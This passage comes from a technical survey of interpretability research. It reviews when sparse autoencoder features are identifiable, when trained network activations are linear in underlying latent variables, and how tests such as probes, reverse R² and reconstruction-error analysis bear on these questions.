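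A TopK step does not avoid the problem, because it only selects which linear readings to keep. Two features that are active together still change each other's values unless their mutual readings are zero.

Together, the rank argument and the uniqueness theorem imply that a standard SAE with n atoms never reaches zero error on data that meets all four premises, when n is greater than d and k is at least 2. If it did, then by the theorem its codes would be the true codes up to order and scale, which the rank argument shows its encoder cannot produce. Only versions of the theorem that tolerate errors are therefore relevant to ordinary SAEs, though the exact version can apply to methods that search for each code in several steps.

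The simple encoder also does worse in experiments. With 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 active at a time, an iterative search recovered both the codes and the dictionary about 10% better than an SAE, measured by correlation with the true ones.

### Conditions for stable SAEs

Nelson and colleagues show that codes can be ambiguous even when every run learns the same dictionary. In their impossibility theorem, they construct a dictionary for which any encoder can be replaced by an equally accurate one that uses different atoms on some inputs. For example, with k = 2, a dictionary could contain four atoms in one plane: (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. The activation (3, 3) is then 3 times the first atom plus 3 times the second, and also √5 times the third plus √5 times the fourth. Four atoms in a plane violate the spark condition, so the impossibility theorem is consistent with Hillar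 and Sommer's theorem. The impossibility theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but doesn't establish whether SAEs learn them.

With imperfect reconstruction, the spark condition is too weak to exclude such ambiguity, because two very different codes might give almost the same activation. Compressed sensing uses a stronger requirement, the restricted isometry property:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

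for every sparse code z, with δ below 1. The difference between two k-sparse codes has at most 2k nonzero entries. If the property holds for all codes with that many entries, codes that are far apart give activations that are far apart, and small errors cannot confuse them.

This property is as hard to verify as the spark condition, so Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations of atoms that the SAE uses, namely the union of the supports of any two inputs. They call this the approximate restricted isometry property. It can be estimated from samples, but it gives no guarantee for inputs from a different distribution.

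Their estimate uses the matrix of dot products between 80 atoms that respond strongly to the same input. If the atoms are perpendicular, all eigenvalues of this matrix are 1, and if they are linearly dependent, at least one eigenvalue is 0. The average squared distance of the eigenvalues from 1 was 0.183 for a standard TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, and 0.114 after they added a penalty on this distance to the training objective. These averages don't show that the condition holds, because one zero eigenvalue among 80 adds only about 0.013 to the average but violates the requirement that δ is below 1.

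Another assumption, called sufficient richness of supports, concerns the data. For every atom, there must be two inputs whose supports have only that atom in common, and for any two atoms, there must be two inputs with disjoint supports, each containing one of the atoms. This is far weaker than requiring all C(n, k) supports to appear in the data, but it still excludes an atom that is active only when some other atom is.

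If these assumptions hold and feature values vary enough within each support, two SAEs with small reconstruction errors must have nearly the same atoms and codes. While translating an early version of the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, the team found a gap at the pigeonhole step. They had assumed that each support contains one sufficiently varied batch of codes, but the other SAE might spread that batch over several of its own supports. The corrected assumption is that the codes for each support fill a region with positive volume, which ensures that some sufficiently varied batch falls within a single support of the other SAE.

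This theorem compares two SAEs with each other and does not refer to true features. If the activations lie on a curved surface that flat patches approximate closely, the theorem guarantees that both SAEs choose nearly the same patches. This agreement is statistical identifiability, and it can hold even if the layer has no linear features.

The reconstruction error also has to be very small. The proof sets an explicit limit of at most B/(24√k), where B is the length of the longest activation. For k = 40 this is about 0.7% of B. The standard SAE on Pythia-160M had a squared error of 0.166 on activations scaled to length one. Its typical error was therefore about 40% of an activation's length, or about sixty times the limit. The theorem does not cover the SAEs in the paper, although it may still point to the properties that make SAEs stable.

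To test this, Nelson and colleagues first allowed negative code values in the TopK SAE, then added the penalty, and finally replaced the encoder with one that refines its code five times. The table compares pairs of runs that differ only in random seed. "Atoms" is the average absolute cosine similarity of matched atoms, and "supports" is the overlap between the sets of atoms two runs use for the same input. The artificial data are sparse sums of 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, with both positive and negative values.

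| SAE | Atoms, artificial data | Supports, artificial data | Atoms, Pythia-160M | Supports, Pythia-160M | Squared error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 11.3% | 0.813 | 39.8% | 0.166 |
| With negative values | 0.935 | 48.7% | 0.873 | 63.1% | 0.177 |
| With penalty added | 0.933 | 48.7% | 0.858 | 52.6% | 0.179 |
| With refining encoder added | 0.999 | 99.7% | 0.797 | 37.5% | 0.148 |

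On the artificial data, the final version is almost perfectly stable, even though its error is still several times the theoretical limit. On Pythia-160M, the same version has the lowest error and the least stable atoms and codes. On activations from DINOv2, an image model, the refining encoder also has the lowest error and the least stability.

Nelson and colleagues say the difference arises mainly because training on real activations fails to reach the best solution, and that the SAEs may also be too small. Alternatively, the activations may not be sparse sums of fixed atoms, in which case a better encoder would have no single correct code to converge on. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the artificial data differ from the real activations in all of these respects.

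### Disagreement between training runs

Under the uniqueness theorems, two SAEs trained on the same data can disagree only if at least one of them reconstructs the data imperfectly or the data do not satisfy the theorems' premises. Paulo and Belrose found that two runs on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. They attribute the disagreement to the training objective, which has many local optima where training can stop. The theorems concern exact or near-exact solutions and do not guarantee that training will find one.

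They count a feature as shared only if the encoder directions and the decoder directions both pair it with the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. On Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 atoms shared 42% of their features. Across nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active atoms per input reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

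Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly reliably where the feature would be active. Its nearest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations but should not be read as a complete list of the features a model uses.

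In reply, Song and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched atoms of TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. The two findings are compatible because they use different measures. The average includes partial credit for imperfect matches and compares only decoders, whereas the count of shared features gives no partial credit and also compares encoders. Song and colleagues also used half as many atoms, trained on a different part of the network, and chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. Agreement in their results depended strongly on how often a feature was active, with an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most frequent. Rare features may matter most to someone searching a model for unusual behaviour.

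The size of the dictionary can also lower agreement between runs, even when the learned features are accurate. When Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 atoms on artificial data from 80 true ones, the best-matching atoms had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true atoms, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77. The surplus atoms differed from run to run. With 80 atoms for 800 true features, both figures fell, to 0.75 and 0.60. Hillar and Sommer's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both dictionaries have exactly n atoms. For real networks n is unknown, which is one reason to report stability across seeds and describe SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends.

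*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* partly solves the problem of local optima. It presents a training method that adjusts each encoder bias to control how often its atom is active, and proves that a simplified version of the method recovers all the true features under certain conditions. This shows that training can find the unique solution, not only that one exists. But the proof assumes that the activations come from a statistical model that makes each one a sparse sum of fixed feature directions.

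## Whether training makes the feature-to-activation map linear

The uniqueness theorems assume that h = Az. Other theorems are attempts to derive this equation from training. For networks that learn to predict labels or words, they give conditions under which the best network's activations are linear in the latent variables underlying its inputs, which serve as the features here.

A derivation would matter because recovery can be impossible when the map is nonlinear. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent sources from their mixtures, for example single voices from recordings of several people talking at once. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews the linear case, in which ICA can succeed if the sources are not normally distributed. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that independence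 is not enough to identify the sources of nonlinear mixtures. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) explains that one can combine any two variables into a new one that is independent of the first.

For example, a person's height carries no information about their weight percentile among people of the same height, so the two are independent. Together, they determine the person's height and weight. The same is true of weight and the height percentile among people of the same weight, so independence gives no reason to prefer either pair. If activations were an arbitrary nonlinear function of the features, assuming that the features are independent would leave the same ambiguity. The 1999 result does not concern sparsity, but Hillar and Sommer's proof for sparse codes also fails without linearity.

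Extra information about each input, such as a class label, can remove the ambiguity. Training a classifier supplies such labels.

### Matching the log-odds

A classifier ends by computing a score uₐ · h for each label a, where h is the activation of its last hidden layer. It then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. That sum cancels in the ratio of two probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio, called the log-odds, is therefore linear in the activation:

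log [q(a) / q(b)] = (uₐ − u_b) · h

The derivation of linearity has four steps:

1. Assume that the true log-odds of the labels are linear in the latent variables z, so that log [p(a) / p(b)] = (wₐ − w_b) · z for some vectors wₐ and w_b.
2. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log q for the correct label. If the network is flexible enough, the minimum occurs where its probabilities equal the true ones.
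3. The log-odds then agree as well, so (uₐ − u_b) · h = (wₐ − w_b) · z for every pair of labels and every input.
4. If h has d dimensions, choose d pairs of labels whose differences uₐ − u_b are linearly independent. Stacking these differences as the rows of a matrix L, and the matching differences wₐ − w_b as the rows of a matrix M, gives Lh = Mz. Since L is invertible, h = L⁻¹Mz.

For example, take two latent variables and three labels. Let the true log-odds be z₁ for label 1 against label 3, and z₂ for label 2 against label 3. Suppose the network has learned the differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) for the same pairs. Then h₁ + h₂ = z₁ and h₁ − h₂ = z₂, so the activation must be ((z₁ + z₂)/2, (z₁ − z₂)/2). If the inputs contain z₁³ and z₂³, the network has to compute cube roots to produce this activation.

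Another training run might learn other differences and therefore another linear mixture of z₁ and z₂. The derivation gives the form h = Az but does not determine A, which still requires sparsity or some other constraint.

### Agreement between networks and with the true latent variables

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) applies the same argument to two networks instead of a network and the world. If two networks give the same probabilities for every input, their log-odds agree. The activations of one are then an invertible linear transformation of the activations of the other, provided the labels' score vectors differ in enough directions to fill the activation space. This diversity condition requires at least d + 1 labels for a layer with d dimensions. The theorem covers the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose labels are the possible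 next tokens.

This theorem concerns statistical identifiability up to a linear transformation. It makes no assumption about where the data come from and does not involve features, so both networks could represent a latent variable through the same complicated curve.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends it to networks with different numbers of dimensions and drops the diversity condition. The linear match then holds only on a subspace. For example, if activations have three dimensions but the score vectors of all tokens differ only in the first two, the third coordinate has no effect on the probabilities. Two networks with identical predictions may then have completely different third coordinates.

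Their title refers to a further result that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all networks with the same predictions or in none. For example, a flat boundary in activation space might separate the texts for which the model would answer "yes" to "Is the text written in English?" from those for which it would answer "no". If one network has such a property, it is not an accident of that network's training run. But the theorem does not establish whether any of these networks has the property.

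*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul et al., 2024) compares learned activations with the true latent variables, which requires a model of the data. In this model, each input has a latent unit vector z, and each class c has a central unit vector v_c. The latent vectors of a class cluster around v_c according to the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere, with density proportional to exp(κ v_c · z). A larger κ makes the clusters tighter. A continuous generating map turns each z into an input and never turns two different latent vectors into the same input.

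If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds κ(vₐ − v_b) · z, which are linear in z, as step 1 above assumes. The activations are therefore linear in the true latent variables at the minimum of the cross-entropy. The labels need not be meaningful. A version of the theorem holds even when every training example has its own label, as long as the data follow the assumed clusters.

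The table gives results from their simulations, each with 1,000 training samples and 100 classes. The score is the share of the variance in the true latent variables that a linear readout of the activations explains on new data.

| Dimensions | Shape of the clusters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | 99.8% |
| 10 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | 97.2% |
| 20 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | 82.1% |
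| 5 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 50 | 65.5% |
| 5 | Normal | 99.6% |
| 5 | Laplace | 85.4% |

The scores are low for 20 dimensions and for tight clusters even though the data follow the assumed model. The theorem describes the best possible network with unlimited data, and real training may fall well short of that.

The last two rows break the assumption about the clusters, but only the Laplace clusters lower the score. A likely reason is that normal clusters of equal spread still produce linear log-odds. The squared terms in their densities cancel in the ratio, while the absolute values in Laplace densities do not. If so, the score depends on whether the log-odds are linear, not on the exact shape of the clusters.

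### Fewer dimensions than latent variables

In the theorem of Reizinger and colleagues, the layer has exactly as many dimensions as there are latent variables. This excludes superposition, the reason for using SAEs. Klindt and colleagues rely on the theorem in their case for sparse coding and acknowledge the mismatch.

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) partly removes this restriction by counting the directions in latent space on which the labels depend, instead of the latent variables. The number of these directions is r. For example, if the labels depend on 16 latent variables only through 8 different weighted sums, r is 8.

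If the layer has at least r dimensions, every network that minimises the cross-entropy satisfies

h(z) = Az + ν(z)

where A has rank r and ν(z) is a part of the activation that does not affect the predicted probabilities. The proof is the log-odds argument above. Training puts no constraint on ν(z), so it may depend on the latent variables in any way. When the layer has exactly r dimensions, there is no room for it and the whole activation is linear.

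If the layer has fewer than r dimensions, no network can match the true probabilities everywhere, because its log-odds vary in too few directions. Zhou and Klindt prove that the best encoder (here the whole map from latent variables to activations) is then generically nonlinear, meaning nonlinear except in special coincidences. If the best encoder were linear, the latent variables could change in a direction that alters the true probabilities but not the activation, and so not the prediction. A nonlinear encoder can choose the best activation for each input separately. They show that a linear encoder could do as well along such a direction only if all labels had the same score vector. But then the network would give every label the same probability on every input, and even a slightly informative linear encoder would do better.

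This proof assumes that the latent variables fill a region of latent space, but exactly sparse variables do not. For example, if only one of two latent variables is active at a time, their possible values lie on two lines in a plane and cover no area. The theorem therefore does not show which encoder is best for exactly sparse features in too few dimensions. Matching the probabilities is still impossible in that case, so the derivation of linearity does not apply either.

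### From a linear map to individual features

Zhou and Klindt give two sets of conditions under which one can go from a linear map to the individual latent variables. One set leads to sparse coding. Let A* be the matrix that turns the n latent variables into the r weighted sums on which the labels depend. This set assumes that the latent variables are k-sparse, A* satisfies the spark condition, and the layer has at least r dimensions.

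The learned matrix A then sends the same vectors to zero as A* does. If Az = 0, the network's log-odds are the same for z as for the zero vector. The true log-odds must be too, so A*z = 0. Both matrices have rank r, so the sets of vectors they send to zero have the same dimension and are therefore equal. The spark condition depends only on this set, so A satisfies it too. Each activation therefore has only one k-sparse code once ν(z) is removed.

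This result assumes that A is known. An SAE must also learn A, which still requires the uniqueness theorems' premises about how varied the codes are. It also trains on the whole activation, including ν(z), which need not be a sparse sum of anything.

The result allows more latent variables than dimensions, as superposition requires. But the labels already compress the n latent variables into r sums, and the network only reproduces that compression. The linear result excludes tasks that depend on more features than the layer has dimensions, such as the toy experiment of Elhage and colleagues, in which the network had to reconstruct all five features from two dimensions. That network stored its features linearly because its encoder was linear by design.

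Under the other set of conditions, each neuron represents one latent variable, so no SAE is necessary. The layer must have exactly as many dimensions as there are latent variables, and the labels must depend on all of them. Latent variables and activations must be nonnegative, and the latent variables must be exponentially distributed within each class. Training must produce the network with the smallest average squared activation among those with the lowest cross-entropy and a fixed amount of variation within classes. Mixing two nonnegative latent variables in one neuron adds a positive product term to the squared activation, so the average is smallest when they are in separate neurons.

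In simulations with five latent variables and a nonlinear generating map, the activations became almost perfectly linear in the latent variables, but the neurons took longer to separate them. The separation score was the average correlation between matched neurons and latent variables. Only 3 of 10 runs reached 0.90 within a million training steps without a penalty on large weights, but all 10 did with a suitable penalty. When the latent variables had random signs, the score fell to 0.05.

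### Experiments on the threshold and on sparse recovery

To test the threshold at r dimensions, Zhou and Klindt used 8 latent variables and 64 labels, with r = 8. They trained linear and nonlinear encoders with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 output dimensions, with ten random seeds per setting and three distributions of latent variables. With 2, 4 or 6 dimensions, the nonlinear encoder matched the true probabilities more closely under all three distributions. With 8 or 10, both encoders matched them almost perfectly. Because the encoders received the latent variables directly, the experiment shows when a linear map is good enough but doesn't test whether a network learns to undo a nonlinear generating map.

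The test of sparse recovery used 16 latent variables, 8 weighted sums and a layer with 8 dimensions. The encoder was linear by construction, so this experiment cannot show that training produces linearity either. It tests what follows if the map is linear. As the cross-entropy approached its minimum, the learned matrix came to map the same directions to zero as A* does.

Sparse search with a known dictionary recovered the latent variables almost perfectly when one, two or three were active at a time. A linear readout explained only about half of their variance, as expected with 8 dimensions and 16 variables. Dictionary learning reached an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true latent variables when only one was active, and did notably worse with two or three.

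A score of 0.86 is low for such an easy case. Hillar and Sommer's theorem allows only one solution here, so the shortfall must come from the learning algorithm or its sparsity penalty, not from ambiguity in the data.

Zhou and Klindt also looked for indirect evidence in real systems, where the true latent variables are unknown. If interpretable neurons represent true latent variables, they should have counterparts in other networks that learned from similar data. Among four image models, neurons with higher interpretability scores had closer counterparts in all twelve directed comparisons, and three language models showed the same pattern more weakly. In recordings from two macaques, the correlations were positive but not statistically significant. These comparisons test whether networks share features, which they could do even if the feature-to-activation map were not linear.

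### The assumption about the labels

The derivation assumes linearity in the labels instead of in the network. The same inputs can have several equally good descriptions in terms of latent variables, and the theorems pick out the one in which the log-odds are linear. Suppose people label pictures of dogs as "large" or "small", and the log-odds of "large" rise in proportion to the logarithm of the dog's weight. Either weight or its logarithm could serve as the latent variable, since each determines the other, but the best network will have activations that are linear in the logarithm and therefore not in weight itself.

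More generally, the activations are linear in whatever functions of the latent variables make up the log-odds. If the log-odds of a label contain the term z₁z₂ as well as z₁ and z₂, the activation must represent the product as well. The map is then linear in three features, one of which is a function of the other two.

The assumption about labels still restricts the data. It holds exactly for some simple kinds of data, such as normal clusters with equal spread, but not for clusters with different spreads, which leave squared terms in the log-odds. It also implies that a network that fits the labels must undo the generating map, even if that map is extremely complicated. But it does not establish that a layer linearly represents the properties people would name, such as weight. Zhou and Klindt regard whether a true sparse process lies behind the data as perhaps a philosophical question.

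### Next-token prediction

A language model computes the probability of the next token with the same softmax formula as a classifier, so the log-odds argument applies to its final layer. But that layer may have too few dimensions. Pythia-160M, for example, computes the probabilities of about 50,000 tokens from 768 numbers. If the true log-odds of these tokens vary in more than 768 directions, Zhou and Klindt's theorem no longer guarantees a linear optimum.

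Another difficulty is that the text so far may leave the latent variables uncertain. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, therefore use a different model of the data. A set of discrete concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generates both the context x and the next token y. Let c be a configuration, meaning one choice of value for every concept. Given c, the context and the next token are independent, so Bayes' rule gives

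log p(y|x) = log p(c|x) + log p(y|c) − log p(c|x, y)

for every configuration that is possible given x and y. Averaging this equation over configurations, with weights p(c|y), and subtracting the same expression for a reference token gives the log-odds of the two tokens. The first term on the right becomes a weighted sum of the numbers log p(c|x), with weights that do not depend on the context. The second becomes a constant for each token. If the remainder from the third term is small, the activation is approximately

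h ≈ A[log p(c|x)] + b

where the brackets stand for the list of log-probabilities of all configurations. The activation is then linear in the logarithms of how probable the context makes each configuration, and not in the concepts themselves.

To keep the remainder small, Liu and colleagues assume that the context and next token together almost determine the concepts, and that different tokens are compatible with similar configurations. They also assume that, once the context is known, changing the next token hardly changes log p(c|x, y). If this last condition held for every configuration and every context, then by the equation above, the log-odds of two tokens given the context would be close to their log-odds given any fixed configuration. Those log-odds don't depend on the context, so the model's predictions would hardly depend on it either. Liu and colleagues intend the condition only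 for configurations relevant to the text, which avoids this consequence but makes it harder to say when the approximation is accurate.

The list of configurations can also be very long, with about a million for twenty yes-or-no concepts. The formula is simpler if the concepts are independent given the context, because log p(c|x) is then a sum with one term per concept. The weights in each row of A add up to zero, so any part shared by all configurations drops out, leaving a linear function of 20 numbers, the log-odds of each concept given the context. The feature "French" would therefore have different values for a text that is certainly French and one that is only probably French.

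These values need not be sparse, because a concept that is clearly absent has strongly negative log-odds rather than zero. The constant b could offset this if every absent concept had roughly the same log-odds in every context, but the theorem does not imply that. The result of Liu and colleagues therefore supports a linear map for language models, but it does not show that the codes are sparse, which the uniqueness theorems also require.

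### Intermediate layers

All of these theorems concern the last layer before the scores. In GPT-style models, the relevant vector comes after a final normalisation step, which is nonlinear. Researchers also train SAEs on earlier layers, whose activations pass through the rest of the network before the scores are computed. Linearity at the last layer does not imply linearity at these earlier layers. For example, a layer whose activation is the cube root of z, followed by layers that cube it, gives the same predictions as a layer whose activation is z.

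In their work on statistical and structural identifiability, Nelson and colleagues obtain a result for earlier layers by limiting how much the later ones distort distances. Suppose that two training runs produce the same outputs and that the later layers of both preserve distances exactly. The map from one run's activations to the other's must then preserve distances too, so it can only be a rotation, a reflection, a shift or a combination of these. If the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the activations of the two runs agree, after such a rigid motion, to within

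ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ

where c and Δ are constants that do not depend on the network. The square root makes the bound grow quickly. With a distortion of 1% it is 0.14, and with 10% it is 0.46. Nelson and colleagues note that the distortion is hard to measure in practice, though common regularisation techniques tend to reduce it. Later layers that discard much of the information in an activation distort distances heavily, because they bring distant points close together.

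For classifiers and language models, this result concerns agreement between runs, not recovery of the true latent variables. Nelson and colleagues extend it to the true latent variables for networks that encode an input and reconstruct it perfectly, provided the generating map nearly preserves distances. The activations are then close to a rigid motion of the latent variables, so they are nearly linear in them. The distance condition is strong because, for pictures, it would require equal changes in the latent variables to always change the pixels by about the same amount.

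## Testing for linearity in trained networks

The theorems about training do not establish whether a layer of a real network satisfies h = Az, so researchers have looked for evidence in trained networks. The usual evidence is a linear probe that accurately predicts a feature from the activation. Such a probe shows that z is a linear function of h, whereas the uniqueness theorems assume that h is a linear function of z. In the earlier example, h = (z, z²), a linear probe recovers z exactly even though h is not linear in z.

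A direct test would predict the whole activation from the feature values and measure what is left over. This requires knowing the feature values independently of the activation, and nobody has a complete list of them for ordinary photographs or text. Some tests therefore use pictures with known contents, and others use an SAE's code as a stand-in for the true features.

### Adding activations

A linear map must be additive, and for a continuous map additivity is enough, because it implies that scaling the input scales the output by the same factor. The comparison of the elephant, the pink ball and the two together tested additivity. Klindt and colleagues repeated it in ViT-B/16, an image-recognition network, with real photographs of a dog, a cat and both animals. They measured the cosine similarity between the sum of the two single-animal activations and the activation for the combined picture,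 and used the similarity between the two single-animal activations as a baseline. Over ten examples, the similarity for the sum was significantly higher than the baseline (p < 10⁻⁵). With raw pixel values instead of activations, it was not significantly higher (p ≈ 0.88).

Activations can beat this baseline without being additive. If three activations have length one and every pair has a similarity of 0.5, the sum of any two has a similarity of 0.58 to the third. The pixel result suggests that this effect alone does not produce a significant difference everywhere, but a stricter baseline would be more convincing. Cosine similarity also ignores length. If the activation for the combined picture were the average of the other two, the test would give a perfect score, although a linear map requires the sum.

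Klindt and colleagues point out a limit to additivity. A blue triangle with a red square contains the same colours and shapes as a red triangle with a blue square. An additive network whose only features were the two colours and the two shapes would therefore have the same activation for both scenes. A network that distinguishes them either has further features, such as "blue triangle", or is not additive.

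Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ran a larger test on three families of image models (CLIP, SigLIP and DINO). Their datasets label every image with its value for several concepts. In dSprites, for example, the concepts are shape, orientation, size, colour, and horizontal and vertical position. They averaged the activations of all images that share a value, such as "square", to get a vector for that value. Then they tried to rebuild each activation by adding one vector per concept. With six concepts of ten values each, this would mean using 60 vectors to rebuild the activations for a million combinations.

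The sums explained between 40% and 60% of the variance, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. In models where the sums explained more, linear probes also worked better on combinations missing from their training data. But Uselis and colleagues measured the variance only after discarding every direction that linear probes for the concepts do not use and rescaling the rest to equal variance. About half of the variance was unexplained even in the part of the activation that the probes use.

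Even a perfect score would not have been enough for the uniqueness theorems to apply. If each concept value counts as an on-off feature, the sum has the form h = Az with a sparse z. But because every image has exactly one shape and one colour, one could add the same vector to all the shape atoms and subtract it from all the colour atoms without changing any activation. The new atoms would not be reordered or rescaled versions of the old ones. The theorems exclude this ambiguity by assuming more varied supports, a separate premise from linearity.

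### Why a random network passes a linear probe

Probes have a further weakness, which Kutluozen and colleagues explain with a classical result about random features. Take a layer of d units, each of which computes a randomly chosen nonlinear function of the input. Many smooth properties z of the input can be written as an average over all the units that could have been drawn, with a suitable weight β for each:

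z(x) = E[β(ω) ψ_ω(x)]

Here ω stands for the random parameters of a unit and ψ_ω(x) for its output. The actual layer is a sample of d such units. A probe that gives unit i the weight β(ωᵢ)/d computes a sample average, so its expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. For k latent variables, some linear probe has a total squared error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

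K bounds the units' outputs, and R measures how large the weights β have to be, which depends on how complicated the latent variables are as functions of the input. The argument involves no training. A weighted sum of enough random functions will approximate almost any smooth target.

Good reconstruction and interpretable atoms, two common measures of SAE quality, are also weak evidence that a network has learned a sparse set of features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs for the trained models, and their atoms got similar interpretability scores.

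### Predicting activations from features

Kutluozen and colleagues propose to run the regression in the other direction as well. Reverse predictivity is the share of the activation's variance that a linear function of the latent variables explains:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖h − Wz − μ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

W and μ are the matrix and the constant vector that give the best prediction, and h̄ is the average activation. One can always write h = Az + μ + ε, where ε is uncorrelated with z. Then

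R²_rev = V_z / (V_z + V_ε)

where V_z and V_ε are the variances of Az and ε, summed over all coordinates. For the activation (z, z²), with z spread evenly between −1 and 1, these are 1/3 and 4/45, so the reverse R² is 0.79. For (z, 3z²) it is only 0.29. A probe recovers z perfectly in both cases.

A linear function of r latent variables can span at most r directions of activation space, so the reverse R² cannot exceed the share of variance in the r directions where the activations vary most. Kutluozen and colleagues call this limit the ceiling. Because it differs between networks, they also report scores as a fraction of it.

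They first tried the measure in a simulation with two latent variables, using a fixed set of 256 random cosine functions to turn these into inputs for a small ReLU network. When the network's weights were random, a probe's R² was close to 1 at widths of about 100 and above, but the reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. They then trained the network, together with a linear readout, to output the latent variables. At a width of 1,024, the probe's R² was 1.000 with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The reverse R² was 0.99 with weight decay and 0.78 without it.

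Their explanation is that reading a variable from a direction with little variance requires large weights, so the penalty favours networks in which the latent variables account for most of the variance. Without the penalty, nothing in the training objective removes the remaining variance, much as Zhou and Klindt's theorem does not constrain the part ν(z) of the activation.

The network trained with weight decay is also an example of a nonlinear input map with a linear feature-to-activation map. A ReLU network applies a different linear formula for each combination of active units. This network used about 1,988 combinations on 2,000 test inputs, yet its activations were almost exactly linear in the two latent variables.

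To test pretrained models, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 20,000 cartoon scenes, each with four people and two animals, half in an underwater style and half in a Western style. The table shows how well the 12 position coordinates and the activations predict each other. The DINO models learned from unlabelled images, DeiT from labelled images, and CLIP from images with captions. "Random" is the same architecture with untrained weights.

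| Model | Probe R², trained | Probe R², random | Reverse R², trained | Reverse R², random | Share of ceiling, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 38% |
| DINOv3 base | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 31% |
| DINOv3 large | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 26% |
| DINOv2 base | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 35% |
| DeiT base | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 27% |
| CLIP base | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 27% |

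Training increases by about sevenfold or more the share of variance that is linear in the positions, but about three quarters or more of the variance remains unexplained in every model. On photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes, DINOv3 base and CLIP reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling, compared with 7% to 11% for random weights.

These numbers do not refute h = Az, because the score depends on which factors the researchers chose, and everything else in the activation counts as unexplained. In the cartoon scenes, for example, the facing directions and skin colours of the four people also vary. A layer that represented thousands of features in a perfectly linear way could score very low on any 12 of them. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude only that the chosen factors do not dominate the activations.

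They also note that a factor gets a low score if the network encodes it faithfully but along a curve. If an activation goes once around a circle as an angle goes from −180° to 180°, the angle explains only 30% of the variance, while its sine and cosine together explain all of it. The choice of coding can reverse a comparison. On 3D Shapes, a set of simple rendered scenes, the random version of DINOv3 base scored 0.56 higher than the trained one when cyclic factors were coded as sines and cosines, but the trained version scored 0.08 higher when every factor was coded as a single number.

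High scores can also be misleading. Raw pixels from 3D Shapes have a reverse R² of 0.84, because a few simple factors explain most of the variation in the images. A network that hardly changed its input would therefore score well on this dataset without having learned anything.

The cartoon scenes also bear on the assumption that a feature keeps the same direction in every context. Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on one drawing style and tested them on the other. For DINOv3 base, the average correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65, and with random weights it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. The trained network's directions thus carry over in part, although this is again a test of the readout.

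### What sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct

Language models come with no list of latent variables, but an SAE supplies candidate features, and its reconstruction error is the part of the activation that these fail to explain. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split this error in two:

h − ĥ = Bh + n

B is the matrix that, together with a fitted constant, best predicts the error from the activation h. Bh is called the linear error, and the remainder n is called the nonlinear error. If an SAE has missed features whose directions are nearly perpendicular to those it has learned, a linear map can pick out the missed features' contribution, so they should appear mainly in Bh.

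They applied this to SAEs for two sizes of the language model Gemma 2 and for Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations. Depending on the SAE, B explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error. Larger dictionaries had smaller errors, and a smaller share of each error was linear. In the middle layers, when the number of active atoms was held fixed, the nonlinear error stayed a roughly constant share of the activation's variance as dictionaries grew, so the improvement came almost entirely from the linear part. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat.

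Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAE itself may introduce most of the constant nonlinear remainder, through inaccurate atoms and codes, so the remainder is not clear evidence against h = Az. An SAE's encoder is nonlinear, so its errors need not be a linear function of the activation even when the activation is a perfect sparse sum.

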